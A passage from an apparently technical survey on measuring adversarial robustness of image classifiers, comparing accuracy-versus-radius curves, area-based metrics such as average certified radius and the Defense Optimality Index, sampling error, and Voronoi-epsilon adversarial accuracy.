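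Upper bounds are more useful for rejecting a classifier. Suppose someone has run the full 12,000-query ensemble on an established classifier and wants to know whether a new one improves on it. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking the new one with only 4,000 queries per image, on the same images. More queries can only lower its curve, so if the curve is below the established classifier's at every radius, it will stay below and the other 8,000 queries are unnecessary. In their example, under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below C6's after 12,000. At 8/255, C9's accuracy is 36.0% and C6's is 66.7%. If the 4,000-query curve is close to the established one or above it, the attack has to continue.

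This is a prediction of the full ensemble's ranking, which may differ from the true ranking because C6's curve is also an upper bound. C9 could be the more robust network at 8/255 only if the ensemble had missed working perturbations for more than 300 of the 1,000 images on C6. That is unlikely, because C6's score under AutoAttack is nearly the same, at 66.5%.

### Crossing curves

Many curves cross, so which classifier is more robust depends on the radius the adversary is allowed. Of the three classifiers on a line, f3 is more accurate than f1 at radii below 1.5, and f1 is more accurate than f3 between 1.5 and 3.

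Risse and colleagues prove that the more accurate of two classifiers can change arbitrarily often as the radius grows. Given two lists of radii with none in common, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second. This is possible because both curves can be step functions that drop by the same amounts, once near each listed radius. The curve of the classifier that should be better at that radius drops just after it, and the other curve drops just before it.

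They also found that the ranking changed among five small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table shows the networks' accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent, converted from their error rates. Margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 62 | 32 | 8 |
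| Robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin and adversarial | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin in two norms at once | 46 | 26 | 9 |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three radii are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, so a paper could have reported any of these rankings. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single radius and only five examined the whole range.

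Training for a particular radius may cause some curves to cross. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and the slope of each curve changed at about 0.1. They take this as a possible sign of overfitting to the radius, since training can lower the error at 0.1 by moving the decision boundary just beyond that distance from the data.

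Two curves can also cross more than once. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output. Standard adversarial training is more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (87.3% against 84.9%), but TRADES is more accurate at 8/255 under a many-step attack (56.8% against 48.3%). TRADES still leads at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), but by ε = 0.15 (about 38/255) standard adversarial training is ahead again. Dong and colleagues also found that the number of attack steps can change which classifier is more accurate, and they urge researchers to use curves as their main measure.

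#### How many curves cross?

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten radii. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places across these radii. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

The ImageNet result can be consistent with another of their findings, that they saw only one pair of networks, I1 and I3, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the reference radius of 4/255. The rankings cover radii on both sides of the reference, so they can also reflect crossings below it, which that count leaves out.

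Without ties, a network can move two places only if it changes order with at least two others. Each such change involves two networks, so at least ten pairs must change order for ten networks to move two places each. If only I1 and I3 cross beyond 4/255, at least nine other pairs must change order at smaller radii. Ties could reduce this number, for example at radii where several networks have an accuracy of zero and their order is arbitrary.

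The tables in the same paper show that other ℓ∞ curves cross. At 4/255, I3 has an accuracy of 54.1% and I10 has 53.1%, but the area under I10's curve is larger, so I10 must be more accurate at some other radii. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, C4 has an accuracy of 67.9% at 8/255 and C6 has 66.7%, but C6 has the larger area. The tables do not show where these curves cross.

Crossings below the reference radius are expected, because networks with high clean accuracy are often less robust. For example, RobustBench's lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 network has higher clean accuracy than its highest-ranked one. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues suggest interpreting the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as a difference in the radii at which the two kinds of network are most robust.

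### The area under a maximum-norm curve

When curves cross, ranking the classifiers by a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each radius. The most common such number is the area under the curve, which for a_max over all radii equals the mean minimum adversarial distance.

To see this, take a single input with minimum distance r. Its own curve is 1 for radii below r and 0 above, so it encloses a rectangle of height 1 and width r. The full curve is the average of these single-input curves, so its area is the average of their areas:

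∫ a_max(ε) dε = (r(x₁) + … + r(x_N)) / N.

Whether an input with r exactly equal to ε counts as correct makes no difference, because a single radius has no width.

The ten distances 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 31, so their mean is 3.1. The area under the curve, added up in strips one unit wide, is also 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.1.

The two zeros have to stay in the average. Without them the mean distance is 31/8 (about 3.9), the area for a classifier with no errors on clean inputs. A mean distance reported only for correctly classified inputs is therefore not the area under the accuracy curve.

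The classifiers f1, f2 and f3 have the same area under the curve. The distances for f2 and f3 have a mean of 1.5. Those for f1 average 0.5 in the right class and 2.5 in the left, so the wide margins offset the narrow ones and the overall mean is also 1.5. But a perturbation of 0.1 is enough to make f1 misclassify 5% of its inputs, while f2 and f3 lose no accuracy until ε = 1.

A few very robust inputs can also dominate the mean. If the largest of the ten distances were 38 instead of 8, the area would nearly double, from 3.1 to 6.1, although the curve would not change at any radius below 8.

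The median distance, the radius at which the curve passes 50%, avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues list it and accuracy at 8/255 among the older measures. It doesn't reflect how far the curve extends on either side of that radius, and the two measures can rank classifiers differently. Under the many-step attack, a defence that adds random noise inside the network has a median distance of 0.018 and an accuracy of 23.5% at 8/255. A network trained for certification has a smaller median distance, 0.016, but a higher accuracy, 34.3%.

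#### Cutting the area off at a largest radius

Many researchers stop the curve at a largest radius, ε_max. The area under it then equals the mean of min(r, ε_max), so each input contributes its distance, capped at ε_max. With ε_max = 4, the ten inputs contribute 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the area is 2.4. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends this measure and treats finding a suitable ε_max as a separate problem.

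Some training methods optimize nearly the same quantity. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add a penalty of max(0, d_max − r) for each correctly classified training input, where d_max is a distance set in advance. Lowering this penalty raises min(r, d_max), and therefore the area up to d_max. Misclassified inputs receive an ordinary training loss instead. As expected, Ding and colleagues report good average accuracy over several radii.

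Dividing the area by ε_max gives the average accuracy against an adversary whose budget is equally likely to be any value from 0 to ε_max. This is a strong assumption about the adversary, and it depends on the scale used for the budget. If all values of ε² were equally likely instead, the classifiers would be ranked by mean squared distance, which is about 3.3 for f1 and 2.3 for f3, so f1 would rank clearly above f3 instead of tying with it. Whether one curve lies above another at a given radius does not depend on the scale.

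### The area under an exact-norm curve

Each input contributes to the area under an exact-norm curve the total length of the ranges of radii at which the adversary cannot get it misclassified. If the adversary succeeds only at norms between 1 and 2, the input's contribution is infinite, because it includes every radius above 2 as well as those below 1.

This happens with f2, whose exact-norm accuracy returns to 1/2 by ε = 6 and stays there, so the area under the curve grows without limit. The area is 3.75 up to ε = 10 and 48.75 up to ε = 100, while for f3 it is 1.5 in both cases. By this measure, f2 looks 2.5 times as robust as f3 with the first cutoff and more than 30 times with the second, although their maximum-norm curves are identical.

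For images, if an input counts as correct when the sphere around it contains no valid image, the area under the exact-norm curve is infinite for every classifier. The area therefore has to be computed up to a maximum radius, and the choice of that radius largely determines the result.

### Chance levels and starting accuracy

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) defines the accuracy-robustness area as the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, up to the radius where the two meet. A classifier that always answers "cat" therefore has an accuracy-robustness area of zero. The ordinary area under its maximum-norm curve would grow without limit as the radius increases, because the curve is flat at 10%.

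They measure ε as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. One of their comparisons shows how the area can favour a network that is worse at small radii:

| | Adversarially trained network | Network of Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Radius at which accuracy falls to chance | about 0.03 | about 0.07 |
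| Accuracy-robustness area | 0.0124 | 0.0197 |

Both curves are roughly triangular, so half the base times the height gives nearly the same areas, 0.0121 and 0.0204. The curves cross at about 0.013, which is an ℓ2 norm of about 0.72 for a CIFAR-10 image. The adversarially trained network is therefore ahead at the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a leaderboard at that radius would reverse the ranking by area. Woods and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure has no arbitrary upper radius. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects that the measure uses the entire curve above chance, regardless of the planned application.

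Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the starting accuracy instead. For an accuracy curve f and an interval from ε₀ to ε₁, their measure is

R = (area under f from ε₀ to ε₁) / (f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)).

For the ten inputs, between 0 and 8, R is 3.1/(0.8 × 8), or about 0.48. R is 1 if accuracy does not change over the interval. Kunhardt and colleagues divided by the starting accuracy because they wanted to compare networks for digits with networks for objects, which start from different accuracies. But this division also removes a real difference between classifiers. The classifier that always answers "cat" gets an R of 1 because its accuracy stays at 10%. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R is misleading if the two tasks have different chance levels, but it can also mislead within one task.

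Some of their CIFAR-10 curves, computed with the fast gradient sign method, rise again near the end of the interval, at ε = 0.3. They attribute this to pixels reaching their limits. The rise adds area that a true maximum-norm curve could not have.

The measures give conflicting results even for f1 and f3, which both have 100% clean accuracy. With two classes, chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Measure | f1 | f3 |
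|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ε = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy at ε = 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole area | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Area up to ε = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Area above chance | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| R from 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Adversarial hypervolume

An accuracy curve records only whether each answer is right. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) also uses the classifier's confidence. For each input and each perturbation norm z, they look for the perturbation that makes confidence in the true class lowest. Negative confidence values count as zero. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of this lowest confidence against z, from z = 0 to a chosen radius, averaged over the inputs.

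Their formula fixes the norm at exactly z, but they also say that the lowest confidence can never rise with z. That is true for a ball but can be false for a sphere, as f2 shows. In practice, they run projected gradient descent with increasing budgets and exclude points that count as misclassified, so the result is closer to a maximum-norm measure.

Hypervolume and adversarial accuracy can rank networks in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255, one network has an adversarial accuracy of 72.35% and a hypervolume of 0.702, while another has an accuracy of 60.27% but a hypervolume of 0.750. Guo and colleagues attribute such mismatches to lower confidence in the more accurate networks, either on difficult images or in general, and suggest that this lower confidence could itself be a sign of robustness.

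Confidence is a poor basis for comparing classifiers, because it can change while every prediction stays the same. Suppose a two-class network scores the true class 1 point above the other. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 changes the probabilities to more than 99.99% and less than 0.01%. This raises the hypervolume but leaves the accuracy curve unchanged.

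The main version of the measure also assigns positive confidence to some misclassified images. It uses cross-entropy, scaled so that confidence is 1 when the true class has probability 1 and 0 when that probability is at chance. With ten classes, an image with a probability of 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for another is misclassified but has a scaled confidence of about 0.65. A second version avoids this by using the true class's probability minus the highest other probability. The two networks keep the same order under that version, with scores of 0.429 and 0.508.

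### Average certified radius

Researchers in randomized smoothing often summarise a certified curve by its average certified radius, counting each error as zero. This average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, by the same argument as for a_max. No certified radius exceeds the true minimum distance, so the average is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's mean minimum distance, with the statistical confidence of the certificates.

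Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon average certified radius. They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy samples for certification. All noisy copies get the same answer, so every extra sample raises the certified radius of the inputs in that class. The problem also arises without randomized smoothing, because the true minimum distance of those inputs is infinite. It affects any area under the curve without an upper limit or a chance baseline.

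The number of samples can also change the ranking. Sun and colleagues consider an example with two equally large classes, noise of standard deviation 1, and a confidence level of 99.9%. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy samples per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
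| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead, although it gets every input in the other class wrong.

Easy inputs also get too much weight. The certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which rises steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an input's radius. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a difficult input adds the same amount, even though it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

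To show that this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that neglects difficult images. After an initial phase, the method discards the difficult images. It then shows the network the easiest remaining images more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. On CIFAR-10, it achieved the highest average certified radius of the seven methods they compared, at all three noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for three of the methods at σ = 0.5. Gaussian training adds random noise to the training images, and CAT-RS was the best earlier method by average radius.

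| Training | Average radius | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Neglecting difficult images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Gaussian training is best at radii 0 and 0.25 but has by far the smallest average radius. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods make real progress at large radii. But of the ten papers they examined that claimed a new best result with their own trained models, seven based the claim on the average radius alone, without improving at every radius.

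They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each. The results describe what a training method can achieve when the radius is known in advance, not how any single classifier performs. If the number of noisy samples varies between evaluations, they suggest plotting the distribution of p over the test inputs instead.

### The Defense Optimality Index

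The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of Scionis and colleagues compares a classifier with the best result for each image in a pool of classifiers. For each image, they take the largest of the minimum distances that their attacks found on the different classifiers. The curve of these largest distances is the defence frontier. Then

DOI = (area under the classifier's curve) / (area under the defence frontier),

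where both areas run from 0 to the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. No classifier in the pool has a larger distance on any image, so nothing gets cut off, and the DOI is the classifier's mean distance divided by the frontier's mean distance.

Suppose classifier A has distances of 6 and 2 on two images, and classifier B has distances of 3 and 5. Both means are 4. The frontier's distances are 6 and 5, with a mean of 5.5, so A and B both have a DOI of 4/5.5, or about 0.73. Adding a classifier with distances of 1 and 11 raises the frontier's mean to 8.5 and lowers the DOIs of A and B to about 0.47, although neither classifier has changed.

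A DOI score is therefore meaningful only together with its pool. Adding a classifier to the pool rescales every score by the same factor, so the existing classifiers keep their order. Ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by area and has the same limitations.

The rankings can differ a good deal from those at the reference radius. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, I3 comes first at 4/255 but only fourth by DOI:

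| Network | Accuracy at 4/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I10 | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |

Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9% at a radius of 0.5. But C9 is more robust at larger radii and has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%. C19 is the better choice if perturbations are expected to be around 0.5.

Weak attacks can also distort the scores. If they overestimate the distances for one classifier, its area grows and the frontier may grow with it, which lowers the other classifiers' scores. Scionis and colleagues describe their ranking as independent of ε because users don't have to choose a reference radius, but it gives equal weight to every radius from 0 to the end of the frontier. They advise against relying on area alone and recommend considering where along the curve robustness matters most.

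### When one radius is enough

A single radius is the right choice when the application sets the adversary's budget. If a file format, a sensor or a contract limits the change to 4/255, the classifier with the highest true accuracy at 4/255 is the best one for that use. The maximum-norm constraint already covers smaller changes. Larger changes cannot occur, so accuracy at those radii is irrelevant, but an area under the curve would include it.

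If the perturbation budget is uncertain but has a known range, the curves over that range are enough to compare classifiers. If one classifier is more accurate throughout the range, it is the better choice. If the curves cross within the range, the choice depends on which budgets are more likely or more harmful, and an average accuracy weighted by those factors is easier to defend than the unweighted area under the curve.

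A single radius also makes sense for a leaderboard, where everyone needs the same test and a strong fixed-radius attack is available, but the choice of radius is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues could find no rigorous argument for the usual ℓ∞ radius of about 0.03. A radius can also be too large. An earlier study had used a budget of 0.5 in a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features that a neural network extracts. Liang and colleagues tested 85 ImageNet images and found errors at much smaller distances for every one. A good enough attack at 0.5 would therefore reduce accuracy to 0%, and a comparison at that budget could not distinguish the network they tested from a much weaker one.

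Evaluators should choose the radius before seeing the curves, because choosing it afterwards would let them make either f1 or f3 the winner.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so the measured curve varies with the choice of inputs. For accuracy p on N random inputs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 3.1 points. If two classifiers with accuracies near 50% are each tested on their own random sample of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A 2-point lead would then be very weak evidence that one classifier is more accurate than the other.

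Testing both classifiers on the same inputs usually helps a great deal. Inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and inputs on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out of the difference. Let b be the number that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

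Suppose b = 40 and c = 20 among 1,000 inputs. The difference is again 2 points, but its standard error is about 0.8 points, so the lead is probably real. If the classifiers disagree more often, with b = 120 and c = 100, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the same lead is inconclusive. An evaluation should therefore report b and c as well as the two accuracies.

Scionis and colleagues use a fixed set of 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm. At 8/255, C4 and C19 differ by a single image (67.9% and 67.8%), so their order is not meaningful. I3 leads I10 at 4/255 by ten images, or 1 point. If the two networks' results differ on 100 images, the standard error of that lead is also 1 point. A few images can also reorder networks this close, so some of the movement in the rankings is probably noise.

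The same method works for areas. The area is the mean distance, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the distances divided by √N. For the ten inputs that is about 0.8, which makes an area of 3.1 a very rough estimate. A comparison of two classifiers uses the difference between their distances on each input and the standard error of the mean difference.

Crossings need more care, because comparing two whole curves gives many chances to find a small reversal. One check is to resample the test inputs with replacement many times, keeping the sample size the same, and redraw both curves each time. If the crossing disappears in many of the samples, the data do not establish it.

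A larger test set does not remove errors due to weak attacks or show whether a training method would do equally well if repeated. To compare training on digits with training on objects, Kunhardt and colleagues trained 20 networks of each design on each data set, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights. This pairing keeps lucky starting weights from favouring one data set, just as using the same test inputs keeps an easy sample from favouring one classifier.

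## Reading the curve at large radii, where the true class may change

Every accuracy curve compares the classifier's answer at a perturbed input with the true class of the original input. This comparison is fair only if no allowed perturbation changes the true class. At a large enough radius, the adversary can turn an image of a 3 into one whose true class is 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is right, but its answer counts as an error.

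### Two data points of different classes

Kim and colleagues show the problem with points in the plane and ℓ2 distance. The point (1, 1) belongs to class A and the point (2, 1) to class B. They are 1 apart, so at ε = 1 the adversary can move either point onto the other. A classifier that is right on both unaltered points therefore fails on both under attack. To withstand the attack at (1, 1), a classifier must predict A throughout the ball of radius 1 around it, including at (2, 1), where A is wrong. The best possible adversarial accuracy on the pair is 50%, and a classifier that reaches it has a clean accuracy of only 50%.

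The conflict begins at half that distance. At ε = 0.5 the point (1.5, 1) is in both balls, and whichever class the classifier gives it counts as an error for one of the two inputs. In general, for two inputs of different classes at distance d:

- If ε is below d/2, the balls do not meet, and a classifier can be right throughout both.
- If ε is between d/2 and d, a classifier can be right on both inputs but pass the attack on only one.
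- If ε is d or more, a classifier that is right on both inputs fails the attack on both.

This explains why the curves of f1 and f3 cross. The classes in that example are 2 apart, so the conflict begins at ε = 1, where f3's curve starts to fall. At ε = 1.5 the adversary can move the input 1 to −0.5, where f3 outputs "left", the class of the nearest data, which counts as an error. At ε = 2, f1 has higher adversarial accuracy only because it labels the whole gap "left", which protects the left class but leaves the right one vulnerable.

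### How far apart the classes are

Whether this matters at the usual radii depends on the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels for the study). The table gives the smallest distances reported in the paper. It also includes half the training distance, which is the radius at which the first two balls meet.

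| Data set | Radius used in their tests | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of that | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 27/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. SVHN has the lowest value, 12/255. Yang and colleagues removed a few bad images before measuring these distances. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled "1" in one copy and "5" in the other, so no classifier can get both copies right at any radius.

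They also prove that if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can have perfect adversarial accuracy at every radius below r. One such classifier gives every point the class whose data are nearest. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct.

Ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard design with access to the test images, which would invalidate a benchmark result but shows what the networks can represent. On CIFAR-10, the resulting adversarial accuracy was 99.99% at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. The best network they trained without the test images reached 52.3%. Adversarial accuracy on these images is therefore low at this radius because the networks generalize poorly from the training set,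 not because the classes overlap.

The distance between classes does not by itself determine how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared variants of MNIST in which this distance was the same and found robust accuracies from 91.3% to 98.6%.

These distances can be used to choose where a curve should end. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets its evaluation radius at half the smallest distance between classes, though it tests random changes rather than attacks. This replaces a customary radius with one derived from the data, but the result depends entirely on the closest pair, so a single mislabelled duplicate reduces it to zero. The measured separation also tends to be too large, because a larger sample can contain closer pairs.

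### Invariance-based adversarial examples

More seriously, an image can change class without coming near any image in the data set. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. It exploits a classifier that is not sensitive enough, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit excessive sensitivity.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial case where both failures occur. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each point's class is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is right on nearly all test points. An adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer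 one by enlarging only the ten ignored coordinates, which takes a change of about 0.7 for a typical point. This changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. Ordinary attacks, which keep the point on its own sphere, work only from the outer sphere, so a curve drawn from ordinary attacks on inner points would show no weakness.

The same group then tried MNIST, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the study. For each of 100 random test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted or resized training digits of other classes, found one close to the test digit, and changed the test digit towards it within the norm limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. A change counted as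 successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

The table shows how often the program succeeded. The last two columns give the share of successful examples on which a network's prediction matched the new label the people gave. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

| Limit on the change | People saw a new digit | Ordinary network agreed | Adversarially trained network agreed |
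|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row uses the radius and norm the second network was trained for. That row covers only 21 digits, but the network was wrong on all of them. The changes made by hand succeeded for 26% of digits at ε = 0.3 and 88% at ε = 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that radius, it gave the original label for 96% and the label people chose for 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on only 12%. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer does not change, and at this radius many answers should.

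The hand-altered digits also limit how high a good curve can be. People saw a new digit in 44 of the 50, so a classifier that agreed with them on every image would have an a_max(0.4) of at most 12% on those inputs. An accuracy of 87% at this radius is therefore evidence against the network, though readers can't tell this from the plot without people's labels.

A network can be this insensitive and still do well on unaltered test digits because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and images like the altered ones hardly ever occur in the data. Features that would be poor guides to digits in general can therefore work well on MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it remains useful under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well made networks agree with people more often, although networks trained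 for large radii still did worse than an ordinary one.

The problem also affected networks trained at smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less as the training radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on the examples at 0.3 and above.

These experiments cover only MNIST, the one image data set on which networks were robust at such large radii. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and another in which changes of 32/255 could turn images of one class into another. The first figure is just below 27/255, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, so distances in the data set overstate the radius within which the true class stays the same. Both figures are still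 at least three times the customary radius of 8/255, so the curve is much more reliable up to that radius than at its right-hand end.

### Genuine adversarial accuracy

Stopping the curve early avoids the conflict but leaves larger changes untested. Kim and colleagues cite an attack that fooled certified classifiers with large-norm changes that barely altered what the images showed. A measure for large radii has to include such changes and exclude those that turn the image into a real member of another class.

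Kim and Malde first proposed genuine adversarial accuracy, which tests each point only for the data point nearest to it. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. For a larger ε, the calculation for an input x has three steps:

1. Take all points at a distance of exactly ε from x.
2. Discard those closer than ε to any other data point, because the adversary already reached them at a smaller radius. Also discard those equally near to two data points.
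3. If any points remain, x counts as correct when the classifier is right at the one with the highest loss. If none remain, x drops out of the average.

In the example on a line, nearly every input drops out at once. The points at distance 0.1 from x = 1.5 are 1.4 and 1.6, which are themselves data. If the end points of both intervals count as data, only the four edges, −2, −1, 1 and 2, have any new points to test. The inner edges drop out at ε = 1, where they meet in the middle of the gap. Giving the remaining edges equal weight produces these values:

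| ε | Inputs that count | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| between 0 and 1 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| from 1 to 2 | −2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| above 2 | −2, 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The classifier f1 fails at the edge 1 because it predicts "left" just below 1. The classifier f2 fails at the edge −2 once the adversary gets past −4. Only f3 is correct at every radius. The point −4.1 counted as a success for f2 at ε = 5.6 on the plain exact-norm curve, but it now counts as a failure at ε = 2.1.

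The classifier f3 scores highest because here it is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the class of the closest data point. Kim and Malde prove that this classifier always maximises genuine adversarial accuracy. Any point that survives step 2 has x as its single nearest data point, so the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly gives it the class of x. They also prove that no point is tested for more than one input or at more than one radius. Together the tested points fill the space apart from the data and the ties, so a classifier that scores 100% at every radius must agree with the nearest-neighbour classifier almost everywhere.

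The curve is hard to interpret because its values at different radii are averages over different inputs. It can rise for reasons unrelated to robustness, as f1's does at ε = 1, where the input on which f1 fails drops out of the average. The area under the curve also has no simple meaning.

It is also hard to compute, because removing parts of a sphere can leave several separate pieces, and projected gradient descent cannot easily move from one to another. Kim and Malde acknowledge this difficulty, and an appendix to the 2020 preprint contains a version that uses a ball instead of a sphere. That version became the main proposal in the 2021 revision, which was published in 2023.

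### Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy

The Voronoi cell of a data point x is the set of points closer to x than to any other data point. Kim and colleagues let the adversary use any point in both this cell and the ball of radius ε around x. Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy, a_Vor(ε), is the share of data points for which the classifier is right everywhere in that region.

For (1, 1) and (2, 1) at ε = 1, the boundary between the cells runs through (1.5, 1). The adversary can no longer move either point onto the other, and a classifier that changes its answer at the boundary passes on both. On the line, with only the four edges as data, f3 has an a_Vor of 1 at every radius, f1 has 3/4 at every ε above 0, and f2 falls from 1 to 3/4 beyond ε = 2. No input drops out, so f1's failure still lowers its score at large radii.

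Like a_max, this curve cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ε enlarges the ball and does not change the cell. The curve is also never below a_max, because restricting the search to the cell can only reduce the set of points available to the adversary.

a_Vor and a_max are equal when ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points. Suppose x′ is within ε of x, and every other data point is more than 2ε from x. Then x′ is more than ε from all of those points, so x is its nearest data point and x′ is in the cell of x. So the whole ball lies inside the cell, and restricting x′ to the cell has no effect.

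The distance here is between any two data points, including two of the same class. For inputs of the same class, the cells only change which input an error counts against. If x′ is within ε of x but closer to z, it is also within ε of z, so an error at x′ counts against z. A small pocket of error can lower a_max by counting against several inputs of a class at once, while a_Vor counts each wrong point against only one input. The two curves can therefore differ at customary radii too. For CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, any difference comes from images of the same class, since the cells only begin to exclude points closer to an image of another class at 27/255.

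As ε grows without limit, the region becomes the entire cell. The limit of a_Vor, which Kim and colleagues call global Voronoi-epsilon robustness, is the share of data points for which the classifier assigns the right class throughout the cell. The nearest-neighbour classifier scores 1, and any other classifier that scores 1 agrees with it everywhere except on the boundaries between cells. The limit is a strict test because one misclassified point anywhere in a cell, however far from the data, makes that cell's data point fail.

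#### Computing it

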